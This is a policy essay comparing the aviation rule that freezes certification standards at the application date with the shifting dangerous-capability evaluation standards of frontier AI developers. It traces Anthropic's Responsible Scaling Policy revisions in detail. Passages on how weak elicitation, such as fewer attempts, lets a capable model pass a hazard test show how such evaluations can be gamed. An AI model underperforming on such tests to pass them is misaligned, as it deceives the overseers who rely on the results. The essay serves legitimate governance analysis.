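# Freezing the rules at application: aircraft certification and fixed evaluation standards for frontier AI

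## How aircraft are certified and how frontier AI models are evaluated

Type certification is an aviation regulator's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A new airliner takes years to design and test, and the FAA keeps amending its safety rules in the meantime. The manufacturer must generally meet the rules in force on the day it applied, under the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations). Holding an applicant to the rules of a fixed date, whatever the regulator adopts later, is a freeze.

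Developers of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time, also test their products for danger before release, but no rule like aviation's fixes which version of a test applies. A government or a developer can change the standard while a model is still in training or after the first results have come in. A regulator might tighten a standard to catch one particular product, or a developer might loosen a standard that its own next model is about to fail. Whether freezing the rules at application would help with either problem depends on how alike the two systems are, and they differ in more than the technology.

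### How an aircraft gets its type certificate

Any interested person may apply for a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, but the applicant is usually a manufacturer. According to the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, which governs the whole procedure, the applicant starts by submitting a form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft and whatever preliminary data it has. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing processes, the operating limitations, and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. It stays valid until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date.

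A type certificate alone does not permit any individual aircraft to fly. The manufacturer needs a production certificate to build the design in quantity, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, showing that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

The rules that one design must meet form its certification basis. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a public outline of the process in seven phases, glosses the term simply as "the rule set", but the set is quite specific. Each entry names a paragraph of the regulations and its amendment level, meaning the version of that paragraph that applies. The basis also lists any departures from the general rules:

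- exemptions, which allow a particular product not to comply with a particular rule;
- findings of equivalent safety, for a design that misses the letter of a rule but makes up for it in some other way;
- special conditions, which are extra requirements that the FAA writes for one design because the existing rules do not cover a novel feature.

The FAA's internal order *Type Certification* (2023) requires the applicant to propose this list in its certification plan. The FAA then decides what goes on the list, and an FAA circular calls for a written justification of the choice, including the amendment levels.

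The plan must also explain how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, for example by a ground test, a flight test, an engineering analysis, or similarity to something already approved. Testing begins only when the plan is complete. The manufacturer's own pilots fly the aircraft first and submit a report, and the FAA may then repeat any test or add others. Nobody may alter the test article between the manufacturer's tests and the FAA's unless the FAA authorizes it. At the end, the manufacturer signs a statement that it has complied, and the FAA makes its own finding that the design meets every applicable requirement or compensates for any it doesn't meet, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

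Under that last clause, the agency could in principle reject a design that satisfies every listed rule. Otherwise, the regulations entitle an applicant who meets the conditions to the certificate. The date of the rules matters so much because this entitlement lets a manufacturer spend years building to a known list.

Congress has directed the FAA to prescribe and revise minimum safety standards that applicants must meet. The roles overlap somewhat, because applicants propose methods of compliance and the FAA delegates much of the checking to designees, people outside the agency who in practice include manufacturers' own employees. But designees have no power to set the standards, so one who approves a stress calculation cannot decide how strong the wing must be.

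### What developers test, and how

A frontier model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the program turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights by having the model repeatedly predict text from an enormous body of writing. The developer then makes the model useful by training it on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The developer may release the model as an app, a paid interface for other companies' software, or a download of the weights themselves. The European Commission counts all of these as placing a model on the market.

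Developers often continue training a model after release, and they also change its standing instructions, the tools it can use, and the filters that screen its output. One product name may therefore cover several snapshots, each a fixed set of weights. A snapshot is the nearest thing in AI to an approved aircraft design. Copies of a snapshot are identical, so, unlike aircraft, they need no individual inspection for manufacturing faults. However, a snapshot is harder to characterize than an aircraft design because what it can do depends heavily on the tools and computing time its user supplies.

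A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do if someone tried hard to make it do harm. These evaluations commonly cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model might commit with little human control. The standard for such an evaluation has five parts: the hazard, the tasks, the elicitation (the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning used to bring out the model's full ability), the threshold, and the consequence of crossing it. The table compares an invented model test with a real aircraft test, the reliability flights that the eCFR prescribes for most types of aircraft.

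| Part | Invented test for a model | Reliability flights for an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model enables an unskilled person to break into a company's network | Equipment malfunctions in service |
| Tasks | Steal a marked file from each of 40 simulated company networks | The flight tests that the FAA finds necessary |
| Elicitation, or how the tests run | Standard hacking tools, ten attempts per network, a version of the model trained not to refuse | At least 300 hours for a type of turbine engine new to certificated aircraft, 150 hours otherwise |
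| Threshold | The file stolen from 20 or more networks | "Reasonable assurance" that the aircraft is reliable and functions properly |
| Consequence | No public release until the developer can detect and block hacking requests | No type certificate until the FAA is satisfied |

An aircraft has to work to pass, so the manufacturer has every reason to get the best out of it during the test. A model passes if it does not break into the networks, so a half-hearted attempt to elicit that ability gives the same reassuring score as testing a model that lacks it. Small changes to elicitation can therefore affect the result more, without being noticed, than small changes to any other part of the standard.

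Suppose the model has a 10% chance of stealing the file on each attempt, whichever network it is attacking, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per network, it succeeds on about 4 of the 40. With ten attempts, its chance on each network is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and it succeeds on about 26. The weights, the networks and the threshold of 20 are the same in both cases, but the model reaches the threshold only when it gets ten attempts. Someone could therefore change the result by changing the number of attempts, without altering the published threshold.

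A developer could change the other parts in the same way. It could replace the networks with harder ones, or narrow the hazard to attacks on power stations so that the test no longer covers attacks on ordinary companies. It could also leave the test unchanged and change the consequence from a bar on release to a warning in the documentation.

### Who writes the standard

The regulator supplies every row of the table for the aircraft, but for a real frontier model most rows come from the company that built it. No government licenses frontier models as the FAA licenses aircraft designs. Licensing has had backers, including OpenAI in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Instead, developers began publishing safety frameworks, which explain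 how they test their models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. A framework usually names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The developer chooses these levels and can revise them.

In December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws on frontier AI models. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's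 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In August 2026, the US federal government completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

None of these works like a certification basis, which is frozen at application. The state laws require a developer to have a framework, publish it (with redactions if needed) and assess its models, but they let the developer define its own risk tiers. CSIS notes that most of the regimes it compared also require regular review of the framework, generally at least once a year, so the framework stays open to change. The European duty calls for "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools", and on a natural reading last year's tools stop satisfying it once better ones exist. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, a voluntary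 document that spells out the measures.

Outside evaluation would partly narrow the gap with aviation, but developers would still decide most of what they are evaluated on. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the European code, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory. California and New York dropped the requirement during drafting and ask developers only to disclose whether they used a third party.

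A more basic difficulty with Washington's framework for testing AI models is that its text was still unpublished on 10 September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework came out of a June 2026 executive order that gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). When the White House announced in August that the framework was final, it did not disclose the text, the testing metrics or a starting date, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Aviation's freeze depends on a dated, public text. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed the federal standard for testing AI models.

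Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). These pledges are voluntary too, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Governments can restrict a model even without a licensing system. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That is a stronger step than many regulators could take against a product already in use. But the directive restricted who could have the models, and Anthropic had no standard that it could have read in advance and designed to meet, as an aircraft manufacturer normally does.

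A freeze mainly restrains whoever writes the rules. In aviation that is the FAA, so a freeze protects the applicant. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so freezing one would limit the developer and protect the people exposed to the model. Freezing a future government standard would again protect the developer, possibly against stricter tests that the public would have good reason to want.

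If governments or developers froze the evaluation standard for a frontier model, what would they fix, for whom, and from when until when?

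## How the application date fixes the rules for an aircraft

In the United States, the freeze comes from 14 CFR 21.17, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. By default, an applicant must meet only the rules that have taken effect by the day it applies. If the FAA publishes a stricter rule in May that takes effect in July, a manufacturer that applies in June doesn't have to meet it.

An application needs so little paperwork that a manufacturer can fix its rules long before it has settled the details of the design. It could even file early to avoid an amendment it dislikes, but the time limit makes this less attractive because it runs from the day of filing. Under the eCFR text, an application lasts five years for a transport category aircraft (broadly, airliners and other large aircraft) and three years for anything else. The FAA can approve a longer period only if the applicant shows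 at the time of application that it needs one.

An applicant that runs out of time, or can see that it will, can file a new application or extend the original one. A new application is subject to all the rules in effect on its own date and gets a new time limit. With an extension, the applicant picks a new reference date, which can't be earlier than the date the FAA issues the certificate by more than the original time limit.

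The time limit therefore caps the age of the rules on the day the certificate is issued, not the length of the project. For a large aircraft the cap is five years, unless the FAA agreed to more at the start. A manufacturer can still take ten years over an airliner if it can afford to.

Section 21.17 makes exceptions for a few retroactive provisions in the airworthiness standards, and for separate parts of the regulations on matters such as engine emissions and noise. For noise, the eCFR's *Requirements as of date of application* sets a period of five years for every aircraft, large or small, and the reference date moves forward without any request for an extension. A small aircraft that runs late can therefore have one reference date for noise and another, two years later, for airworthiness. The FAA may also specify requirements other than those in effect on the application date, and section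 21.17 doesn't list when the agency may do so.

### Choosing a newer rule

Manufacturers sometimes want to follow a rule that took effect after they applied, perhaps because it permits a lighter part or a cheaper test. Section 21.17 lets them do so, but they must also comply with any other amendment that the FAA finds "directly related".

The condition matters because regulators often loosen one requirement and tighten another in the same package. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), a proposal to reform the rules for modified aircraft, describes this pattern and concludes that an applicant who uses the relaxed rule must also meet the compensating one. For example, if the FAA were to allow lighter panels in cargo holds because it also required faster smoke detectors, a manufacturer that used the lighter panels but kept its old detectors would produce an aircraft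 less safe than either version of the rules intended.

Deciding which standards are "directly related" takes judgment. Under guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, standards are directly related when they contribute to the same safety objective, for example by building on each other or by covering complementary aspects of the same concern. The agency usually adopted them at the same time as the chosen standard or earlier. American noise rules are stricter, because the FAA must approve the choice and the applicant must accept every noise standard adopted between the date of its application and the date of its choice, whether related or not.

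### An airliner that runs late

Suppose a manufacturer applies for a type certificate for an airliner on 1 March 2020. The application is valid until 1 March 2025. By late 2024, the aircraft clearly won't be ready in time, and the manufacturer expects its certificate on 1 September 2027.

If the manufacturer extends the application, the earliest reference date it may choose is five years before the expected certificate date, which is 1 September 2022. With that date, the aircraft must now meet every applicable amendment that took effect after 1 March 2020 and was in effect on 1 September 2022. It still doesn't have to meet later amendments unless the manufacturer chooses to comply with one or picks a later reference date.

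If the manufacturer files a new application on 1 March 2025 instead, it must meet all the requirements in effect that day. The table shows how these rules apply to four invented amendments if the manufacturer picks the earliest date an extension allows.

| Amendment takes effect | Original application, certificate by 1 March 2025 | Extension, certificate on 1 September 2027 | New application on 1 March 2025 |
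|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Binds | Binds | Binds |
| June 2021 | Does not bind | Binds | Binds |
| November 2022 | Does not bind | Does not bind | Binds |
| June 2025 | Does not bind | Does not bind | Does not bind |

The extension's advantage is that it spares the manufacturer the November 2022 amendment, but another delay could remove that advantage. The American rule counts back from the actual date of issue, so if the certificate comes on 1 March 2028, six months late, the earliest reference date moves to 1 March 2023 and the amendment applies. By then the manufacturer may have finished testing the parts it covers. A cautious manufacturer would pick a reference date some months after the earliest one, accepting a few extra amendments in return for room to be late.

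A new application avoids this problem because its rules stay fixed for another five years, even if the schedule changes within that period. However, for any certificate issued before 1 March 2030, the extension permits an earlier reference date, so a new application means meeting a later set of rules.

The manufacturer could have avoided the choice if it had foreseen the delay. If the FAA had approved an eight-year period in March 2020, the application would have lasted until 1 March 2028, and the aircraft could have received its certificate in September 2027 under rules that were by then seven and a half years old.

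### The European rule

European law works in nearly the same way. Under point 21.A.15 of the EU's certification regulation, an application is valid for five years for large aeroplanes and large rotorcraft, and for three years for other products. Under point 21.B.80, EASA applies the certification specifications that were in effect on the application date. These are the detailed technical standards that applicants use to show that they meet the broader safety requirements in EU law. An applicant who runs out of time has the same choice between filing a new application and extending the old one.

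An applicant for a European extension proposes a new date for its certificate and counts back from that date instead of the day the certificate is issued. For the airliner in the example, this would again give 1 September 2022, but the applicant would know its list of rules as soon as EASA settled the new basis. If it missed the new date, it would have to choose again between extending and reapplying. After a long delay, the American and European applicants face much the same rules, though the European one has a firmer list in the meantime.

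The two texts also differ when an applicant was given a longer period at the start. The American extension counts back from the certificate date by the time limit the FAA set for the original application, so on its wording an eight-year application that overran could keep rules up to eight years old. The European extension counts back five years for a large aeroplane, even if EASA first agreed to a longer period. If an aircraft under each system received its certificate on 1 September 2028, the American reference date could be as early as 1 September 2020 and the European one no earlier than 1 September 2023.

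Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which applies a version of the European rule, limits how long an application is valid so that the standards set at application "do not become outdated", according to its *Period of validity for the application for a type certificate*. The applicant may extend this period more than once, but each extension ties the application to the standards of a later date.

### Where the time limit came from

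The freeze existed before its time limit. In April 1954 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote American airworthiness rules, added the three-year limit to its rules for smaller aircraft. The Board's *Airplane Airworthiness* (1954), which made this amendment, refers to a "long standing rule" that, except in unusual cases, an aircraft need not comply with regulations that take effect after its application. A companion amendment set a five-year limit for transport aircraft, and both amendments took effect on 18 May 1954.

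The Board presented its changes mostly as clarification and gave no reason for choosing three years or five. It gave manufacturers with projects under way more time by counting the period for pending applications from 1 May 1954 instead of the application date.

At first, an applicant that ran out of time had to file a new application and meet all the rules in effect on its date. The 1954 rules required this, as did the original text of section 21.17 (Federal Register, 1964). Under that requirement, the late airliner in the example would have had to meet the November 2022 amendment. The option to extend came later and made the rule more lenient for projects that miss their deadline by a year or two.

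Freezing the rules matters more when they change quickly. According to the FAA, airworthiness standards before the early 1940s changed so little over short periods that a manufacturer who had to reapply for a modified aircraft faced essentially the same rules the original had met. As technology began to change faster, the standards did too, and the application date began to make a real difference to what a manufacturer had to build.

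### Why hold the rules still

The FAA justifies fixing the rules at application on the grounds that a manufacturer needs to know the standards early to finalize the detailed design and give its customers reasonable guarantees about performance. An airline that orders an aircraft before it is built relies on the promised range and fuel consumption, and a new rule that added weight to the structure could make those promises impossible to keep.

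Economists and lawyers have developed a broader argument, mostly outside aviation, about grandfathering, which means letting people who acted under an old rule keep following it after the government changes the rule. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives two reasons why this can benefit society as a whole, not just the people who are excused. Adjusting to a new rule costs money, and the new rule only adds to the benefits that compliance with the old one already provides.

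Suppose, using invented numbers, that the current rule on fuel systems prevents $80 million of accident losses over the life of a fleet, and a new rule would prevent $100 million. Building a new design to the new rule costs an extra $5 million, which is worth spending to prevent another $20 million of losses. Redesigning a finished fuel system costs $40 million, which is more than the $20 million gain. The best policy is therefore to apply the new rule only to new designs. If the new rule prevented $150 million of losses instead, the extra $70 million would justify the redesign, and grandfathering the finished design would be a mistake.

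This argument applies better to the end of an aircraft project than to the beginning, because there may be no finished fuel system to redesign on the day of application. The better reason for freezing the rules so early is that the manufacturer is about to spend money it can't get back.

Suppose a new airliner will cost $5 billion to develop and will then earn $8 billion from sales, after production costs. The manufacturer expects to make $3 billion, so it would refuse to start if it knew that the regulator would demand $4 billion of additional safety features. Once it has spent the $5 billion, it would rather pay the $4 billion and collect the $8 billion than abandon the aircraft, even though it loses $1 billion on the whole project. A regulator could therefore extract far more from a manufacturer after the money is spent than before. Even a regulator that isn't hostile could do this, because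 any official who worries about accidents will find it easier to ask for one more safeguard when the request no longer risks cancelling the project. Manufacturers that expect this may not build the aircraft.

Congress accepted a similar argument about factories and power plants when it exempted existing facilities from the pollution requirements it added to the Clean Air Act in 1977. Hsu (2006) recounts the reasons given at the time: a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, governments shouldn't change the rules partway through, and pollution controls were much cheaper to install during construction. Hsu goes on to criticize what became of the exemption.

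### Why let the rules move

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. Governments normally leave companies to decide how much risk to bear from uncertain fuel prices, demand and competition. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about what the government will do is similar in many respects, so relying on the market seems more efficient than having the government provide relief when policies change. He also pointed out that governments are inconsistent, since they offer no relief when courts gradually change liability rules, for instance, but often provide it when other policies change.

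In the fuel-system example, the $40 million redesign is necessary only because the manufacturer didn't spend $5 million at the start. If it had expected to be held to later rules, spending the $5 million would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of the new rule was greater than one in eight (5 divided by 40). A freeze removes that incentive, so the manufacturer can design to the old standard even if it knows that the FAA is working on a better one that would be cheap to meet.

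How much the freeze matters depends on whether manufacturers can predict new rules. They often can when an agency proposes a rule publicly and takes years to adopt it. They can't prepare for a rule prompted by an accident that hasn't happened yet, and insurance against such a rule may be hard to buy. The freeze removes some of the incentive to design for later rules, but its expiry date restores part of it. Large aircraft programs often run late, and a manufacturer that thinks it might need an extension has good reason to design for amendments adopted in the first few years after it applies.

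Later scholars have been more willing than Kaplow to accept relief in some settings. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, observed that the debate had focused on when relief is justified and largely neglected which institution should decide. Section 21.17 settles most of both questions in advance with a standing rule that covers every applicant, so a manufacturer doesn't need to lobby for relief each time the FAA amends a standard, and the FAA doesn't need to judge whether a particular company deserves it.

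Evidence about the harm from grandfathering comes mainly from pollution control. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program imposed costly requirements to cut sulfur dioxide on new boilers but not on existing ones. This gave old plants an advantage and their owners a reason to keep them running. Nash and Revesz (2007) argued in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that the effect grows if owners can also modernize old plants without meeting the new standards, and that grandfathering without significant limits is hard to justify even on grounds of fairness. Empirical studies have found that rules treating old and new equipment differently delay replacement, raise the total cost of cutting pollution and, in some cases, slow environmental progress.

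There is also a political reason to be suspicious. Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation* explains that existing companies benefit when newcomers face stricter rules, and that legislators can protect their constituents by placing most of the burden on factories that haven't been built yet.

The aviation freeze avoids part of this problem. Any applicant can use it, including a company that has never built an aircraft, and it applies to a product that is not yet on the market. The Clean Air Act exemption protected plants because they already existed, and it had no five-year expiry. Timing can still give one manufacturer a lasting advantage. If two companies develop competing airliners and a costly amendment takes effect between their application dates, the company that applied first can build the cheaper aircraft for as long as it sells the design.

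A type certificate normally has no end date, so a manufacturer could keep building a design under old rules for a very long time. The airliner in the example would be certified in 2027 under the rules of 2022. If it were still in production in 2047, new aircraft would be built to a design based on 25-year-old standards, apart from anything the FAA had since made retroactive or ordered corrected. Repeated changes to an approved design can make this gap even longer. The five-year limit doesn't prevent this, because it restricts the age of the rules only on the day of certification.

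### When old rules are good enough

The freeze is tolerable for aircraft because five-year-old rules are usually still good. American regulators have been revising airworthiness standards since before the Second World War, and little about an ordinary airliner is new to them. But there are fewer rules for new technology. The FAA acknowledges that its regulations can lag behind new designs, partly because it needs experience with a technology before it can write general rules for it. Freezing the rules at that stage would mostly preserve the gaps, which is why the agency can add special conditions.

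The manufacturer must also keep the design close to the one it applied for. It gathers evidence over several years that the design meets its certification basis. A strength test on a wing in year two is useful in year five only if the wing hasn't changed in a way that affects the result. A manufacturer that kept redesigning the wing would have very little valid evidence that it met the rules, even though it knew what they were.

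Most of the dangers to an aircraft also stay much the same during those years. Ice, lightning and metal fatigue will threaten a wing in 2027 as they did in 2022, and they don't adapt to the protections the rules require. But attackers keep looking for new ways to attack an aircraft's onboard computer networks, so an unchanged defense that met every rule in 2022 might fail in 2027.

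## Who changes the standards for frontier models, and when

AI developers can revise their own safety frameworks, so critics accuse them of changing the standard whenever it is about to constrain a new model. The framework histories at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI partly support this accusation. But some of the changes look like good-faith corrections, and one standard stayed in place even though keeping it meant shelving a product.

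### Stricter, looser or corrected

A developer can make a standard stricter, make it looser, or correct a flawed measure. In the invented hacking test, allowing 20 attempts per network instead of 10 makes the standard stricter, and raising the threshold from 20 networks to 30 makes it looser. If the developer discovers that five of the 40 networks have a fault that keeps everyone out, and repairs them, it is correcting a flawed measure.

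Most of the arguments are about corrections, because a correction also makes the standard easier or harder to meet. Repairing the five networks gives the model more chances to reach the threshold, so nobody would suspect the developer of doing it to help itself. If the developer instead removed five networks because the model broke in through a flaw that real companies don't have, that could be just as correct, but it would also lower the score, which helps the developer.

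The developer's stated reason is therefore weak evidence by itself. It counts for more if it would apply equally to any model, and if the developer made the change before it had any indication of how its next model would perform.

### A late test and a narrower security rule

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy originally called for tests every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed tests. A big enough jump in a model's capability would still trigger testing sooner.

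Anthropic adopted the new, looser interval after missing the old one, but the change may also have been a sensible correction. A freeze would have kept the three-month deadline for any model already in development, along with any rushed testing it caused. A regulator in the FAA's position could have granted a one-time exemption for the three days and kept the rule for the next model.

More seriously, the same review found that some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In the hacking example, the number of attempts alone was enough to put the model over the threshold.

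Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite also removed some numbers that auditors could have checked, including a rule to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and a sixfold buffer. The company replaced them with a promise to match the effort of likely attackers. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. That is a fair argument for correcting the numbers, but a promise to match attackers' effort is much harder to audit than a 1% rule. A freeze would have kept the old numbers, which were easy to check but possibly wrong.

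The next change came much closer to a release. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the protections meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to the model.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. Previously, the only insiders excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version defined sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger from a model at this level came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly affected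 the risk.

Critics objected that Anthropic was weakening its standard at the last minute. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees had this kind of access, and if most technical staff did, the exclusion was a large one. Critics also thought that someone might steal the model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that copies could then spread. Some suspected, though this has not been confirmed, that the company's defenses met the new standard but not the old one, since it otherwise had little reason to edit the text that week. One reply was that a developer often understands a risk better as the decision approaches, so a late change can be honest.

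A freeze would have held Opus 4 to the older version of the policy. It would not necessarily have delayed the release, because the policy already allowed interim measures of equal strength, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If Anthropic was right about insiders, it would have spent money for a while guarding against a minor threat, but the freeze would have preserved an important protection if the critics were right. An aviation-style freeze fits this change better than any of Anthropic's others, because the company knew which product was coming and the old rule was still workable.

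### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It would have to stop training or deploying them if they became dangerous faster than it could put safeguards in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It divided the old requirements into plans that Anthropic would carry out whatever its competitors did and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not follow alone. Protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers became one of the recommendations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any protection it already had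 in place.

Anthropic (2026), announcing the new version of its policy, explained what had gone wrong. It had expected to see clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but its models passed most of the quick biology tests and still no one could show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without their help. In the policy itself, it also argues that if careful developers stopped and others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

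Many people who had relied on the old commitment were angry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued in April 2026 that Anthropic had broken promises, even if dropping them was the right decision. It quoted Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". It also quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who had earlier dismissed doubts about the pause by saying its conditions were very clear.

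Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have gotten the impression that the company was binding itself. Both sides describe the policy accurately, because it contained a firm rule about pausing and a procedure for changing that rule. Employees who defended the policy in public tended to mention the rule rather than the procedure.

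The change plainly loosened the policy, but its timing is harder to judge. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the levels with the most demanding requirements. Two weeks earlier, however, it had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the lower of the policy's two thresholds for AI research. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the commitment to write that case, although Anthropic had already started voluntarily publishing reports on similar risks.

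A freeze would have kept the pause commitment in force for every model already in development, but the company might never have honored it. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even under the old policy and, after first reacting negatively, concluded that it was better to be honest about this. A freeze would also have worsened an incentive they describe. A company that decides whether its model has crossed a threshold has a strong reason to find that it hasn't if crossing it brings huge costs or a halt.

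### The reworded threshold for AI research

Anthropic has since revised its policy with version 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April, 3.3 on 26 May and 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. That makes five versions in four and a half months, less than a tenth of the time that an application to certify an airliner stays valid.

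Several of these changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on policy changes, demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but also allowed it to show the full report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

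Version 3.3 made the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons stricter in one respect and looser in another. The old wording covered significant help to attackers with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new wording covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but it applies only if a model can replace the scarce experts such a project would need. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepted replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about the routes to a weapon that the new wording leaves out.

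The threshold for AI research changed the most. It concerns AI systems that speed up the development of better AI, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. The table paraphrases the threshold's wording in each version that changed it.

| Version | In force from | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March 2025 | Lower threshold: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Upper threshold: dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling (growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined) |
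| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and could accelerate further |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace seen without such help, and further acceleration must be likely |

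Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* could be read as referring either to researchers becoming twice as productive or to models improving twice as fast. Version 3.1 adopted the second meaning. If effective scaling normally multiplies by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily achieve that, since experiments also need computing power and time. Anthropic therefore ruled out the reading that its models would probably have satisfied sooner. It wrote in its update log that the rewording did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

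The July revision again made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose that before AI helped with research, models improved by at most 10 points a year on some scale. The easy gains then run out, and without AI the pace would have fallen to 6 points. With AI's help, it is 13. Under the April wording, the developer compares 13 with 6, so the pace has more than doubled. The July wording also requires a comparison with the earlier maximum of 10, and 13 is only 30% higher than that.

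Anthropic's reason was that AI might only be making up for a slowdown from other causes, in which case progress could continue steadily instead of accelerating. It wanted the threshold to mark the point at which AI systems start improving AI dramatically and at a growing rate. That reason would apply to any developer's models, as it should if the change was a genuine correction. But Anthropic's models were also close to the threshold. On 15 July, one week after the new wording took effect, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the position in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

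Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed that threshold. The result was so close that a different comparison could change the answer, and Anthropic chose the comparison used in its own assessment.

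Even so, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing on 10 November 2026. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would not have volunteered the declaration four months after making the threshold harder to reach. However, most of the evidence for the decision is not public. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts.

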